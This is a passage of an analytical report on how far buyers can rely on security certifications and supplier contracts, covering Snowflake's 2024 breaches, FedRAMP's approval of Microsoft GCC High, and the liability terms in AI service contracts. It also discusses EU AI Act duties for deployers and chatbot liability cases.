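Secure defaults like these are a good remedy because they work even if nobody at the customer has read the audit report. A customer still has to help its staff set up MFA, but it can no longer forget to require it. The new default did not cover service users, which are accounts that software uses to log in, so customers still need other safeguards for those, such as a list of permitted network addresses.

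Snowflake also raised the minimum length of new passwords from 8 to 14 characters. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but infostealers can copy them as easily as short ones.

Snowflake took over part of the work but also added customer duties to its contract. The table compares the April 2024 addendum with the August 2024 and 2026 versions of Snowflake's *Security Addendum*.

| Subject | April 2024 | August 2024 | January 2026 |
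|---|---|---|---|
| MFA and lists of permitted network addresses | Explicit duty only for data under stricter standards | Duty of every customer for all human logins | Duty of every customer for all human logins |
| Unusual user activity | Customer must report suspicious activity | Customer must report suspicious activity | Customer must also monitor for it |
| Incidents Snowflake must report to the customer | "A breach of security" affecting customer data | "A breach of security" affecting customer data | A breach of "Snowflake's security" affecting customer data |

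The August contract wording removed the ambiguity about MFA, which strengthens Snowflake's position in any later dispute. But it protects a customer only if somebody acts on it by turning on MFA.

The change in the last row could matter more. When a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password, Snowflake can argue that nobody has breached its own security, so it might have no duty under this clause to give notice. Under the April 2024 wording, it had to notify the customer within 72 hours where feasible. A customer that relies on Snowflake for notice may therefore face more risk than it did before the attacks.

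Snowflake gives customers a tool for finding such problems, the Trust Center, which can show whether an account follows its MFA policy. But under the *Trust Center Terms*, the customer remains responsible for monitoring its users.

### Who has paid so far

People whose data the thieves took have sued both Snowflake and its customers. In October 2024, a judicial panel combined the US federal cases before Judge Brian Morris in Montana. According to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs allege that the thefts exposed the personal information of more than 500 million people. They argue that a "shared responsibility" model made Snowflake and its customers jointly responsible for protecting that information.

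The clearest payments over the breach have come from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, and Judge Morris gave both settlements final approval in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits*, 2025). In December he dismissed the same plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. Snowflake and the plaintiffs had jointly requested the dismissal, so he did not have to decide whether Snowflake was at fault.

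AT&T agreed to a larger settlement of $177 million, which won preliminary approval in June 2025, according to Claims Journal's *AT&T’s $177-Million Data Breach Settlement Wins US Court Approval* (2025). The settlement covers two breaches, only one of which involved Snowflake, so the full amount overstates the cost of the Snowflake theft. AT&T denied responsibility for the criminals' acts. In December 2025, the claims against AT&T in the Montana litigation were on hold until the court in Texas ruled on final approval, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Remand* (2025).

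Snowflake may still have to pay damages. In October 2025, Judge Morris refused to dismiss the claims by consumers and financial institutions. He also let parents and students from the Los Angeles school district continue their negligence and consumer protection claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported. These rulings did not establish that Snowflake was negligent.

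In the *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) section of its annual report, Snowflake wrote in March 2026 that the case was in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. It could not estimate a possible loss, and it faced a separate class action in British Columbia. Snowflake sometimes promises to cover customers' losses from outside claims, but it recorded no material losses from such indemnities in the three years to January 2026. This suggests that customers had recovered little through them, although later claims could change that.

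Lawsuits against Snowflake's customers have also continued. In 2026 a US appeals court ruled that the lending platform LendingTree could not force plaintiffs into arbitration, because the design of its websites meant they had not properly agreed to its terms (Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*).

### Did the badges make customers careless?

The breaches show that customers carried a risk that Snowflake's audits did not remove, but not that the badges led customers to overlook it. At one company, a purchasing manager might have accepted the SOC 2 report without passing its list of customer-side controls to the people who managed the accounts. At another, the administrator might have known about MFA but put it off because users found it annoying. Mandiant would have found the same kind of unprotected account at both companies, although the badge would have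 contributed to the breach only at the first.

Mandiant's results also provide no basis for estimating how many customers run their side of the controls. Suppose Snowflake had 1,000 customers and the attackers could enter only accounts without MFA. Every breached account would lack MFA whether 100 customers had left it off or 900 had. The UK surveys of supplier checks don't measure whether buyers run the controls assumed in a supplier's audit report.

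Snowflake can see which users have MFA, so it could provide much better evidence on implementation. If it published the share of customers that required MFA before the attacks, after the new policy of July 2024, and after the change of default, researchers could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the default. To test for harmful displacement, they could check whether the same company protects equally sensitive data less carefully at services that have a SOC 2 report than at services without one.

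Checking the settings would have been worth the effort whatever the badges showed. Suppose a customer has a 30% chance of having an account without MFA, and a check costing $200 would catch the problem nine times out of ten. Suppose also that such a gap carries a 1% chance of a $3.5 million loss, the size of Neiman Marcus's settlement, or $35,000 on average. The check then prevents an expected loss of

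0.30 × 0.90 × $35,000 = $9,450

Snowflake's SOC 2 report would not lower the 30%, because the auditor did not examine the customer's list of users.

The lawsuits may show whether any customer reasoned this way. According to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*, Judge Morris's court ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material about its post-breach investigation and cybersecurity spending, and fined the company $5,000 for "discovery abuses". Records of how Ticketmaster evaluated Snowflake before buying would be even more useful, especially if they showed who read the audit report and what that person did about the controls left to Ticketmaster.

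## FedRAMP and Microsoft GCC High: one security review reused by many agencies

US federal agencies have less choice than Snowflake's customers had about how much weight to give a badge, because a statute requires them to reuse existing security reviews. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) organises these reviews for cloud services. The Office of Management and Budget set it up in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, runs it. An outside assessor examines the service and FedRAMP reviews the resulting package of documents. Any agency can then use the package instead of starting again.

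### What an agency may skip and what it must decide

Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), an agency must first find out whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorisation. If so, the agency must use the existing assessment "to the extent practicable". The statute also creates a presumption of adequacy, so the agency treats the assessment and its supporting documents as an adequate basis for its own decision.

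The presumption applies to the documents and does not establish that the product is safe enough for a particular use. Each agency still issues its own authorisation to operate (the formal decision to put a service into use) and remains responsible under federal law for protecting its information. An agency head can add requirements where there is a "demonstrable need". An agency that finds a package wholly or substantially deficient must record its reasons. For example, the Department of Agriculture could accept an assessor's tests of a provider's encryption but would still have to decide whether to store farmers' bank details in the service and which staff should see them. The statutory section is due to expire in December 2027.

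### The case for reuse

ProPublica reports that before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Some agencies kept their own processes after FedRAMP began. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023) cites reports that a FedRAMP authorisation often took six to 12 months and cost more than $500,000, so repeating even part of that work at each agency would be expensive.

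Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some agencies' own reviews were also poor, and FedRAMP had authorised many of the packages despite missing details. In September 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was still urging agencies to "trust one another" and reuse reviews, as Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reported.

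However, the central review became a bottleneck. FedRAMP (2025) said it began the 2025 fiscal year in crisis, with final authorisations taking more than a year and only a little over 350 services authorised in 13 years. Many agencies therefore did their own reviews using FedRAMP's standards, which let them start using a product while FedRAMP was still examining it.

### How GCC High won approval

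Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of its approval, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's staff evaluated it. FedRAMP's public Marketplace then listed the product as "in process", and the package reached FedRAMP's reviewers in April. The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how information moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without these diagrams, a reviewer cannot tell whether an email is unprotected anywhere along its route.

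Microsoft said drawing these diagrams for every service in GCC High was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where encryption began and ended. A former reviewer told ProPublica that they never got past Exchange.

Microsoft hired and paid two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, but still recommended the product. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the loss of its accreditation.

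In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start over. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High at Justice, supported him. Her department depended on the product by then, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official responsible if it were seriously hacked. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the decisions on GCC High.

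FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But in its summary, the team noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using GCC High, and judged an authorisation with continued oversight to be the "better value". FedRAMP authorised the product on December 26, 2024.

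### How good are the replies?

Microsoft maintains that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet federal requirements. Bergin conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. The GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that its system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors and that assessors should report problems in their formal findings.

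Microsoft's complaint about the missing standard is only partly convincing, because FedRAMP had sent the company a template and the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. The evidence for the assessors' private warnings is weaker, since it comes from a former reviewer and Kratos disputes it. The 2024 review is the strongest evidence against the approval, because a new team looked at different material and was no more satisfied than the previous team.

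The reviewers complained that they could not tell how secure GCC High was. This does not prove that it was insecure, and ProPublica reports no breach of it. Chinese hackers did steal senior officials' emails in 2023, but from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised earlier.

### The notice to agencies

FedRAMP attached a cover report to the GCC High package. According to people familiar with the report, FedRAMP used it to describe the package's deficiencies, note that the product carried unknown risks, and urge agencies to review the package carefully and ask Microsoft any questions. The report is not public, so it is unclear how specific the warnings were. To know what to ask, an agency would need a specific warning, such as that nobody had verified the encryption of Teams messages, rather than a general mention of unknown risks.

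Agencies should have been able to read the warning notice, because the law reproduced by FedRAMP requires a secure system for sharing authorisation packages with them. Defence contractors such as Boeing also bought GCC High, because the Pentagon requires their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards. The duty to share packages covers agencies, so a contractor may have seen the authorisation on the public Marketplace but not the notice.

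No agency is publicly known to have done further checks because of the notice, but agencies rarely publish such reviews, so some may have. The notice should have raised their estimate of p, the chance of a defect, and made more checks worthwhile. But it may not have raised d, the chance that a check would find the defect. FedRAMP had asked for the diagrams for years without getting them, and a single agency was unlikely to do better. If 24 agencies had each repeated FedRAMP's first 480 hours of review, they would have spent 11,520 hours and might still not have obtained the diagrams.

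The Justice Department does not appear to have checked Microsoft closely. In 2025 it discovered that Microsoft used China-based engineers to service its cloud systems, despite the department's rule against non-citizens doing such work. A department employee said officials learned this from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, but acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

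Auditors have found gaps in other agencies' checks. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring, which means checking controls and vulnerabilities after approval, for only three of the eight systems. For two systems, they could not show that they had reviewed the provider's security reports. The sample does not represent the whole government, and GAO did not test whether FedRAMP approval caused the gaps. Still, a notice asking agencies to look carefully is a weak safeguard if some don't review the reports they already receive.

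### Reliance by agencies and deference by FedRAMP

The GCC High case combines two failures: agencies relied on an approval that left important questions open, and FedRAMP deferred to agencies' existing use of the product. The Justice Department's approval had signalled to other agencies that GCC High met federal standards, and their adoption then became a reason for FedRAMP to approve it too. Ten agencies using GCC High could look like ten favourable judgements even if nine had simply followed the Justice Department.

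Skipping a check that the reviewers never completed is harmful displacement, but an agency can correct this mistake if it reads the package and is able to do the missing check. Deference to existing use is harder for buyers to correct, because it makes the approval itself less informative. Suppose 80% of products are sound, and a normal review approves 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the others (these figures are invented). The chance that an approved product is sound is

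(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 95%

If FedRAMP instead approved every widely used product, and such products were no safer than others, the chance that an approved product was sound would stay at 80%, so 20% of approved products would be unsound instead of 5%. A buyer who saw only the badge could not tell which kind of approval the product had received.

FedRAMP had a serious argument for approving GCC High. A refusal would not have removed the product from the agencies, because replacing a widely used email and document system is slow and expensive. Authorising it with conditions gave FedRAMP some continuing influence, and Microsoft says it has met those conditions. For existing users, this may have been the least bad option. The argument was much weaker for giving new buyers the same assurance, since they had nothing to replace. Approving a product because it is already widely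 used also gives suppliers an incentive to spread their products before they answer the reviewers' questions.

### AI services

FedRAMP has given certain AI services priority since August 2025. They must be conversational tools for routine use by federal workers, and FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- protection and separation of customer data
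- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council
- availability through a GSA purchasing programme
- the ability to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's faster process, called 20x, within two months

None of these is about the model's behaviour, so an agency that uses ChatGPT to summarise benefit applications has to test for itself whether the summaries leave out an applicant's disability.

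The 20x process relies more on measurements of security and less on written descriptions. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) announced that AI services would no longer need an agency sponsor to enter FedRAMP's queue. The table shows where four suppliers stood in early November 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). Class C corresponds roughly to FedRAMP's old "moderate" level and Class B to "low".

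| Supplier | Product | Status under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, under the full process |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Class C, under the pilot |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Class B, under the pilot |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Has begun the process |

Demand from agencies only moves an AI service up the queue, and there is no public evidence that FedRAMP has approved one because agencies already used it. But agencies could again adopt services faster than reviewers can assess them. ProPublica noted in a follow-up article that suppliers had offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents, and warned that agencies could find it costly to leave once prices rose. As Will reported, FedRAMP says that products certified in the 20x pilot are already widely used across government, but that it lacks the data to show this.

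### Staffing and reforms

ProPublica reported that FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former employees called it little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA replied that oversight had become stronger and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide. The statute divides the work in much the same way. However, under a 2024 White House memorandum, FedRAMP was expected to validate providers' security claims itself, and agencies often lack the staff to do so. If neither FedRAMP nor the agencies validate the claims, the judgement is left to assessors whom the providers pay.

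In May 2026 Waterman told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that FedRAMP intended to take over both initial and ongoing certification from agencies. He also said "a couple" of certifications under the older process had cost FedRAMP $1 million. If that means two, its entire budget would pay for only 20 such certifications a year, so it can hardly expand without a cheaper process.

FedRAMP also needs more experts. It plans to hire 15 people for two-year terms, but MeriTalk reported in July that the program could at first consider only applicants with veterans' preference. Waterman wrote that FedRAMP's future was "pretty dark" if it could not hire people with private-sector cloud experience.

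Some recent reforms make the badge easier to interpret. In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approvals "certifications", which helps distinguish them from an agency's own authorisation. According to FedRAMP's change log (2026), Marketplace pages have shown corrective action plans and each product's certification history since July. If GCC High's page had shown such a plan in December 2024, contractors could have seen a warning too. Since November the pages have listed the outside services each product depends on and whether they are FedRAMP certified, so buyers can find some carve-outs more easily. But in July FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how many agencies depend on one review.

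The new entry level, Class A, builds on an existing outside assessment, and SOC 2 Type 2 is the first kind that FedRAMP accepts. This spares suppliers some duplicate work, but it also means a report like those described in the Delve allegations could help a supplier get a federal badge, unless FedRAMP's own checks catch the problem.

No official inquiry into the GCC High authorisation appears to have become public since ProPublica's investigation. GAO's auditors began work on their June 2026 report in April 2025, before ProPublica published, so the report was not a response to the investigation. The Defense Department was already investigating Microsoft's use of China-based engineers when ProPublica published its findings.

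## AI supply contracts: who bears the loss when a model fails

When a company buys a certified AI service, the supplier's contract largely determines who pays for the model's expensive mistakes. The standard business terms published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft differ in their details, but all four leave the customer with most of the cost of a wrong answer or action.

### What suppliers promise about output

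Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the service and its outputs "as is", with no warranty (a contractual promise about quality) that the outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. A customer who gets a wrong answer will therefore struggle to show that Anthropic broke a promise.

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". A customer could have relied on this warranty if a documented setting for blocking certain websites didn't work. The warranty would have been little use if the model invented a refund policy, because OpenAI also declined to guarantee that output would be accurate.

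Anthropic and OpenAI both make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic's customers must decide whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them, and must warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI made its customers "solely responsible" for all use of outputs.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also set suitable limits, give clear instructions and review the agents' actions. These duties resemble the customer-side controls in a SOC 2 report, and customers can likewise fail to carry them out. If a company lets an agent spend up to $1 million when its job needs only $10,000, the excess risk comes from the company's own settings, which no audit of OpenAI would examine.

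In its cloud terms, Google (2025) forbids customers to use its services for "High-Risk Activities", broadly those where a failure could injure people or damage property. A customer that ignores this ban breaches the contract, which would weaken any claim against Google.

The main systematic comparison of AI contracts comes from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts and so has a commercial interest in them. In figures published in March 2025 through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, TermScout reported that 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability, while only 33% offered to cover customers against intellectual property claims and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI's terms are better than most by these measures. Small suppliers probably account for much of the difference, since TermScout did not weight suppliers by sales.

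### Caps and excluded losses

A liability cap limits what a supplier must pay even if it has clearly broken the contract. Anthropic's cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and it also applies to negligence claims. OpenAI used the same measure in its May 2025 agreement. Its current agreement, in force since January 2026, keeps the cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Google's standard cloud terms and Microsoft's customer agreement for subscriptions also limit liability to 12 months' fees.

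Most of these contracts also exclude categories of loss. Anthropic will not pay for lost profits, revenue, data or goodwill, and OpenAI excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Suppose an AI agent takes an online shop offline for a weekend. The shop pays a contractor $20,000 to repair the damage and loses $400,000 in profit. Under Anthropic's terms, the shop could claim at most the $20,000, even if it had paid much more in fees.

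OpenAI's exceptions to these limits were broader than Anthropic's, which cover only indemnities. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applied to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI broke its security promises, a customer could also claim lost profits, but only up to the cap.

California law governs both suppliers' contracts with most customers outside Europe. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury. An ordinary model error would rarely count as wilful.

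It will be hard to find out how often customers recover anything, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send most disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private. The lawsuits over Trustwave's $80,000 cap at least produced public rulings on what the contract meant.

### Copyright: the risk suppliers agree to carry

Suppliers accept much more liability for copyright claims. If someone sues a paying customer alleging that Claude's output, or the data used to train Claude, infringes intellectual property rights, Anthropic will defend the case and pay any judgment without a cap. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* noted that Anthropic introduced this protection around the end of 2023, after Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others.

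Ordinary business use can breach these conditions. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes to the output, the customer's inputs, or the combination of the output with other technology. OpenAI's wording is stricter in places, as its protection does not apply where the customer modified the output or ignored a relevant safety or citation feature. Under a literal reading, a marketing team could lose the protection by cropping a generated image, even if the cropping had nothing to do with the infringement.

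Coverage also depends on the product. OpenAI excludes beta services and Prompt-to-Voice, its tool for creating synthetic voices. Google's published list of covered services includes Gemini Enterprise and generally available versions of Gemini used through its Vertex AI platform. Google applies the protection automatically, so customers do not have to amend existing contracts. Microsoft requires companies that build their own applications on its hosted OpenAI models to keep certain safeguards in place.

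Suppliers have good reasons to treat copyright differently. The developer chose the training data and can defend that choice in the same way for every customer, but it knows much less about how a particular customer will use the model's answers.

The protection does not cover other claims by outsiders, and the customer may have to pay for some of them. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to indemnify OpenAI against outside claims related to applications they had built or to "Customer Content", which included the model's output. The cap did not apply to indemnities, so a company paying $600,000 a year could have owed OpenAI several million dollars if its chatbot misled the public and the victims sued OpenAI. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its rules.

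### Whether a badge has contractual force

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires the company to maintain an ISO 27001 certificate and yearly SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports (a SOC 3 is a short public version of a SOC 2). This requirement covers only the services Google lists for each certificate or report. Google would breach the contract if it let the certificate lapse, but a customer would have no claim under this clause if a Gemini agent deleted the wrong files while the certificate was current.

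Google uses broader wording in a compliance guide for financial institutions, where it "commits to comply with" a list of standards that also includes PCI DSS. The guide refers readers to the addendum for the contractual terms. A bank that cares about PCI DSS should check that its own contract mentions it.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise less about their badges. The table compares what the three suppliers' contracts provide.

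| Subject | Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* | OpenAI (2025) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badges | Supplies reports such as SOC 2 on request, "to the extent available" | May supply a summary of its audit reports | Must maintain ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SOC 3 |
| Customer's own audit | Normally once a year, at the customer's expense | Once a year where data protection law requires it, unless the law lets a summary of audit reports replace it | Where privacy law requires it; customers can also "audit" by reading Google's reports |
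| Customer agrees that security is appropriate | Yes | No such clause | Yes |

The second row shows contract terms that let assurance documents displace the customer's own checks. Google's customers can rely on the work of an auditor Google appointed, and OpenAI can offer a summary instead of an inspection. This is often efficient, and it avoids the security risks of letting thousands of customers into the same data centres. But these clauses concern data protection, and none of them gives the customer a way to test whether an agent does its work correctly.

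The third row could matter in a dispute because Anthropic and Google ask customers to agree that the security measures are appropriate for the data. A customer that signed without reading the reports has agreed without assessing the measures, and the supplier could cite that agreement after a breach.

A badge shown only on a website is even harder to rely on. In its May 2025 terms, OpenAI described them as the complete agreement between the parties, replacing earlier statements. Such clauses make it hard to argue that a logo or sales presentation was a binding promise. A supplier that knowingly lied about a certificate could face a fraud claim, but one that honestly displays a genuine certificate makes no extra promise.

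### A $5 million error

A food distributor pays $600,000 a year for an AI agent that orders stock. The agent misreads a sales forecast and buys fresh food that nobody wants, at a cost of $5 million. The contract caps the supplier's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Even if the supplier is liable for the error, the distributor recovers at most

min($5,000,000, $600,000) = $600,000

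and bears the other $4.4 million before insurance. It could easily do worse:

| Situation | Most it can recover | Loss it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is liable for the whole loss | $600,000 | $4,400,000 |
| Supplier is liable, but all except $300,000 is an excluded loss | $300,000 | $4,700,000 |
| Supplier is liable, but the customer has paid only three monthly bills | $150,000 | $4,850,000 |
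| Supplier broke no promise | $0 | $5,000,000 |

The last row is the most likely outcome under terms that provide outputs "as is". The third row is easy to overlook. A cap based on fees already paid is lowest when a customer has just started using an agent and knows least about its mistakes.

Suppose the supplier has a SOC 2 report and a certificate for its agent. If the contract does not mention them, every figure in the table stays the same. The badges may make the error less likely, but they do not change who bears the loss.

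A clause requiring the supplier to keep the certificate would help only if the supplier let it lapse and the distributor could show that this caused the loss. Even then, the 12-month cap would limit recovery to $600,000. To shift more of the loss to the supplier, the contract needs a promise about the agent's behaviour and a higher cap for breaking it. For example, the supplier could warrant that the agent will never place an order above $50,000 without human approval, and accept a separate cap of three times the annual fees for breach of that warranty. If the agent then placed such an order, the distributor could recover up to $1.8 million and would bear at least $3.2 million.

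The cap also affects how much checking is worthwhile. By the decision rule in the first section, a $50,000 test that catches half of such defects pays for itself if the chance of a defect is above

$50,000 / (0.50 × $4,400,000) ≈ 2.3%

Without compensation, the threshold would be 2%. The supplier's promise to pay up to $600,000 therefore gives the distributor hardly any reason to test less. A buyer that skips the test because it expects the supplier to cover the loss has misread the contract, and a badge could make that mistake more likely.

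### The case for caps

Suppliers cannot see most of the risks their customers take. The same model might suggest restaurant names for one customer and order millions of dollars' worth of stock for another, and both might pay similar prices. The second customer can easily reduce its risk by limiting the size of orders, but it would have less reason to do so if the supplier covered every loss.

Without liability caps, suppliers would also have to charge more, as the judge in the Trustwave case pointed out, but the increase matters less for large contracts than for small ones. If one customer in 100 lost $5 million each year, full cover would cost the supplier an average of $50,000 per customer a year. That is about 8% of a $600,000 contract, which some buyers might be willing to pay. For a customer exposed to the same loss but paying $6,000 a year, that $50,000 is more than eight times the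 fee.

The more serious problem for suppliers is that many customers could have losses at once. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 customers and a faulty update causes a $5 million loss at 2% of them. Without liability caps, the supplier would owe $1 billion. The average loss per customer doesn't reflect this risk, and a bankrupt supplier would not pay its customers in full anyway.

Caps weaken the supplier's financial reason to prevent rare, expensive errors, as Trustwave's cap did. A higher cap for specific failures the supplier controls, such as an agent exceeding a spending limit, would be a better remedy than unlimited liability for every wrong answer.

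### Who can negotiate

The standard terms allow negotiation. Anthropic accepts written amendments signed by both sides, and a separately signed contract overrides Google's online terms. But Anthropic describes its liability limits as "an essential basis of the bargain", which suggests it won't give them up easily.

Buyers have the best chance of negotiating better terms if they spend a lot, can credibly choose another supplier, or need particular terms by law. EU banks and insurers are in the last group because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to obtain access, inspection and audit rights from technology suppliers that support critical functions. This helps them get better audit clauses, but the Act does not require a higher cap on the supplier's liability.

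Government buyers can also get different terms. Anthropic's terms for US agencies buying through the reseller Carahsoft limit advertising to comply with federal purchasing rules. Vendors must make changes like this to sell to the government, so they don't show that an agency could get Anthropic to accept more liability.

A small company that accepts the terms online has little chance of changing them, but it has more control over how much it can lose. It might let an agent draft orders but not send them, or limit each order to $5,000. These limits reduce the possible loss whether or not the supplier would have been liable, and they cost less than a legal dispute.

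### What the law requires of deployers

The EU AI Act places duties directly on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. A supplier can help a deployer meet these duties, but the deployer cannot get rid of them by contract or by accepting a certificate.

Some duties already apply in December 2026. Since August 2, 2026, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, AI-written text on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when using emotion recognition on them.

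Stricter duties will apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding whether people get credit. These were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Deployers will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the right training and authority
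- make sure that the input data they control is relevant
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report if it poses a serious risk
- keep the logs they control for at least six months

Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI to score consumers' credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

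A company that deploys a general-purpose tool may take on a provider's more demanding duties if it changes what the tool is used for. For example, if it uses a chatbot sold for office work to rank job applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system, and the supplier's badges would not have covered that use.

The Act does not give the food distributor a claim for its $5 million. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims for damage caused by AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

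The new EU Product Liability Directive won't help the distributor either. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for purely financial losses. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

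The directive could instead add to a company's liabilities. If a defective AI system in a home heating controller started a fire, the family could claim compensation from the manufacturer, whatever the terms of the manufacturer's contract with its AI supplier. A company that substantially modifies such a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

### Claims by people outside the contract

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's mistakes. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this.

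Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its own website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

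*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can also be directly responsible. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let claims against Workday continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

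Mobley never signed Workday's contract with the employers, so a liability cap in that contract would not limit his claim. Suppliers therefore have a reason to care about harm to outsiders even when their liability to customers is small, although proposed safe harbours for certified developers could weaken that reason. Even if a supplier is liable, an employer remains liable under discrimination law for its own hiring decisions.

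Outsiders do not always win against suppliers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the answer. The same warning might not protect a deployer. Moffatt had good reason to believe an airline's answer about its own fares, even though the correct information was one click away.

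### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance might pay for some of the distributor's remaining $4.4 million, but many ordinary policies would not cover this kind of loss even without an AI exclusion. General liability insurance mainly covers other people's claims for injury, property damage and certain advertising harms. Professional liability insurance covers claims by clients, and cyber insurance usually requires an attack or a system failure. If an agent works as designed but orders too much food, the loss may fall outside all three.

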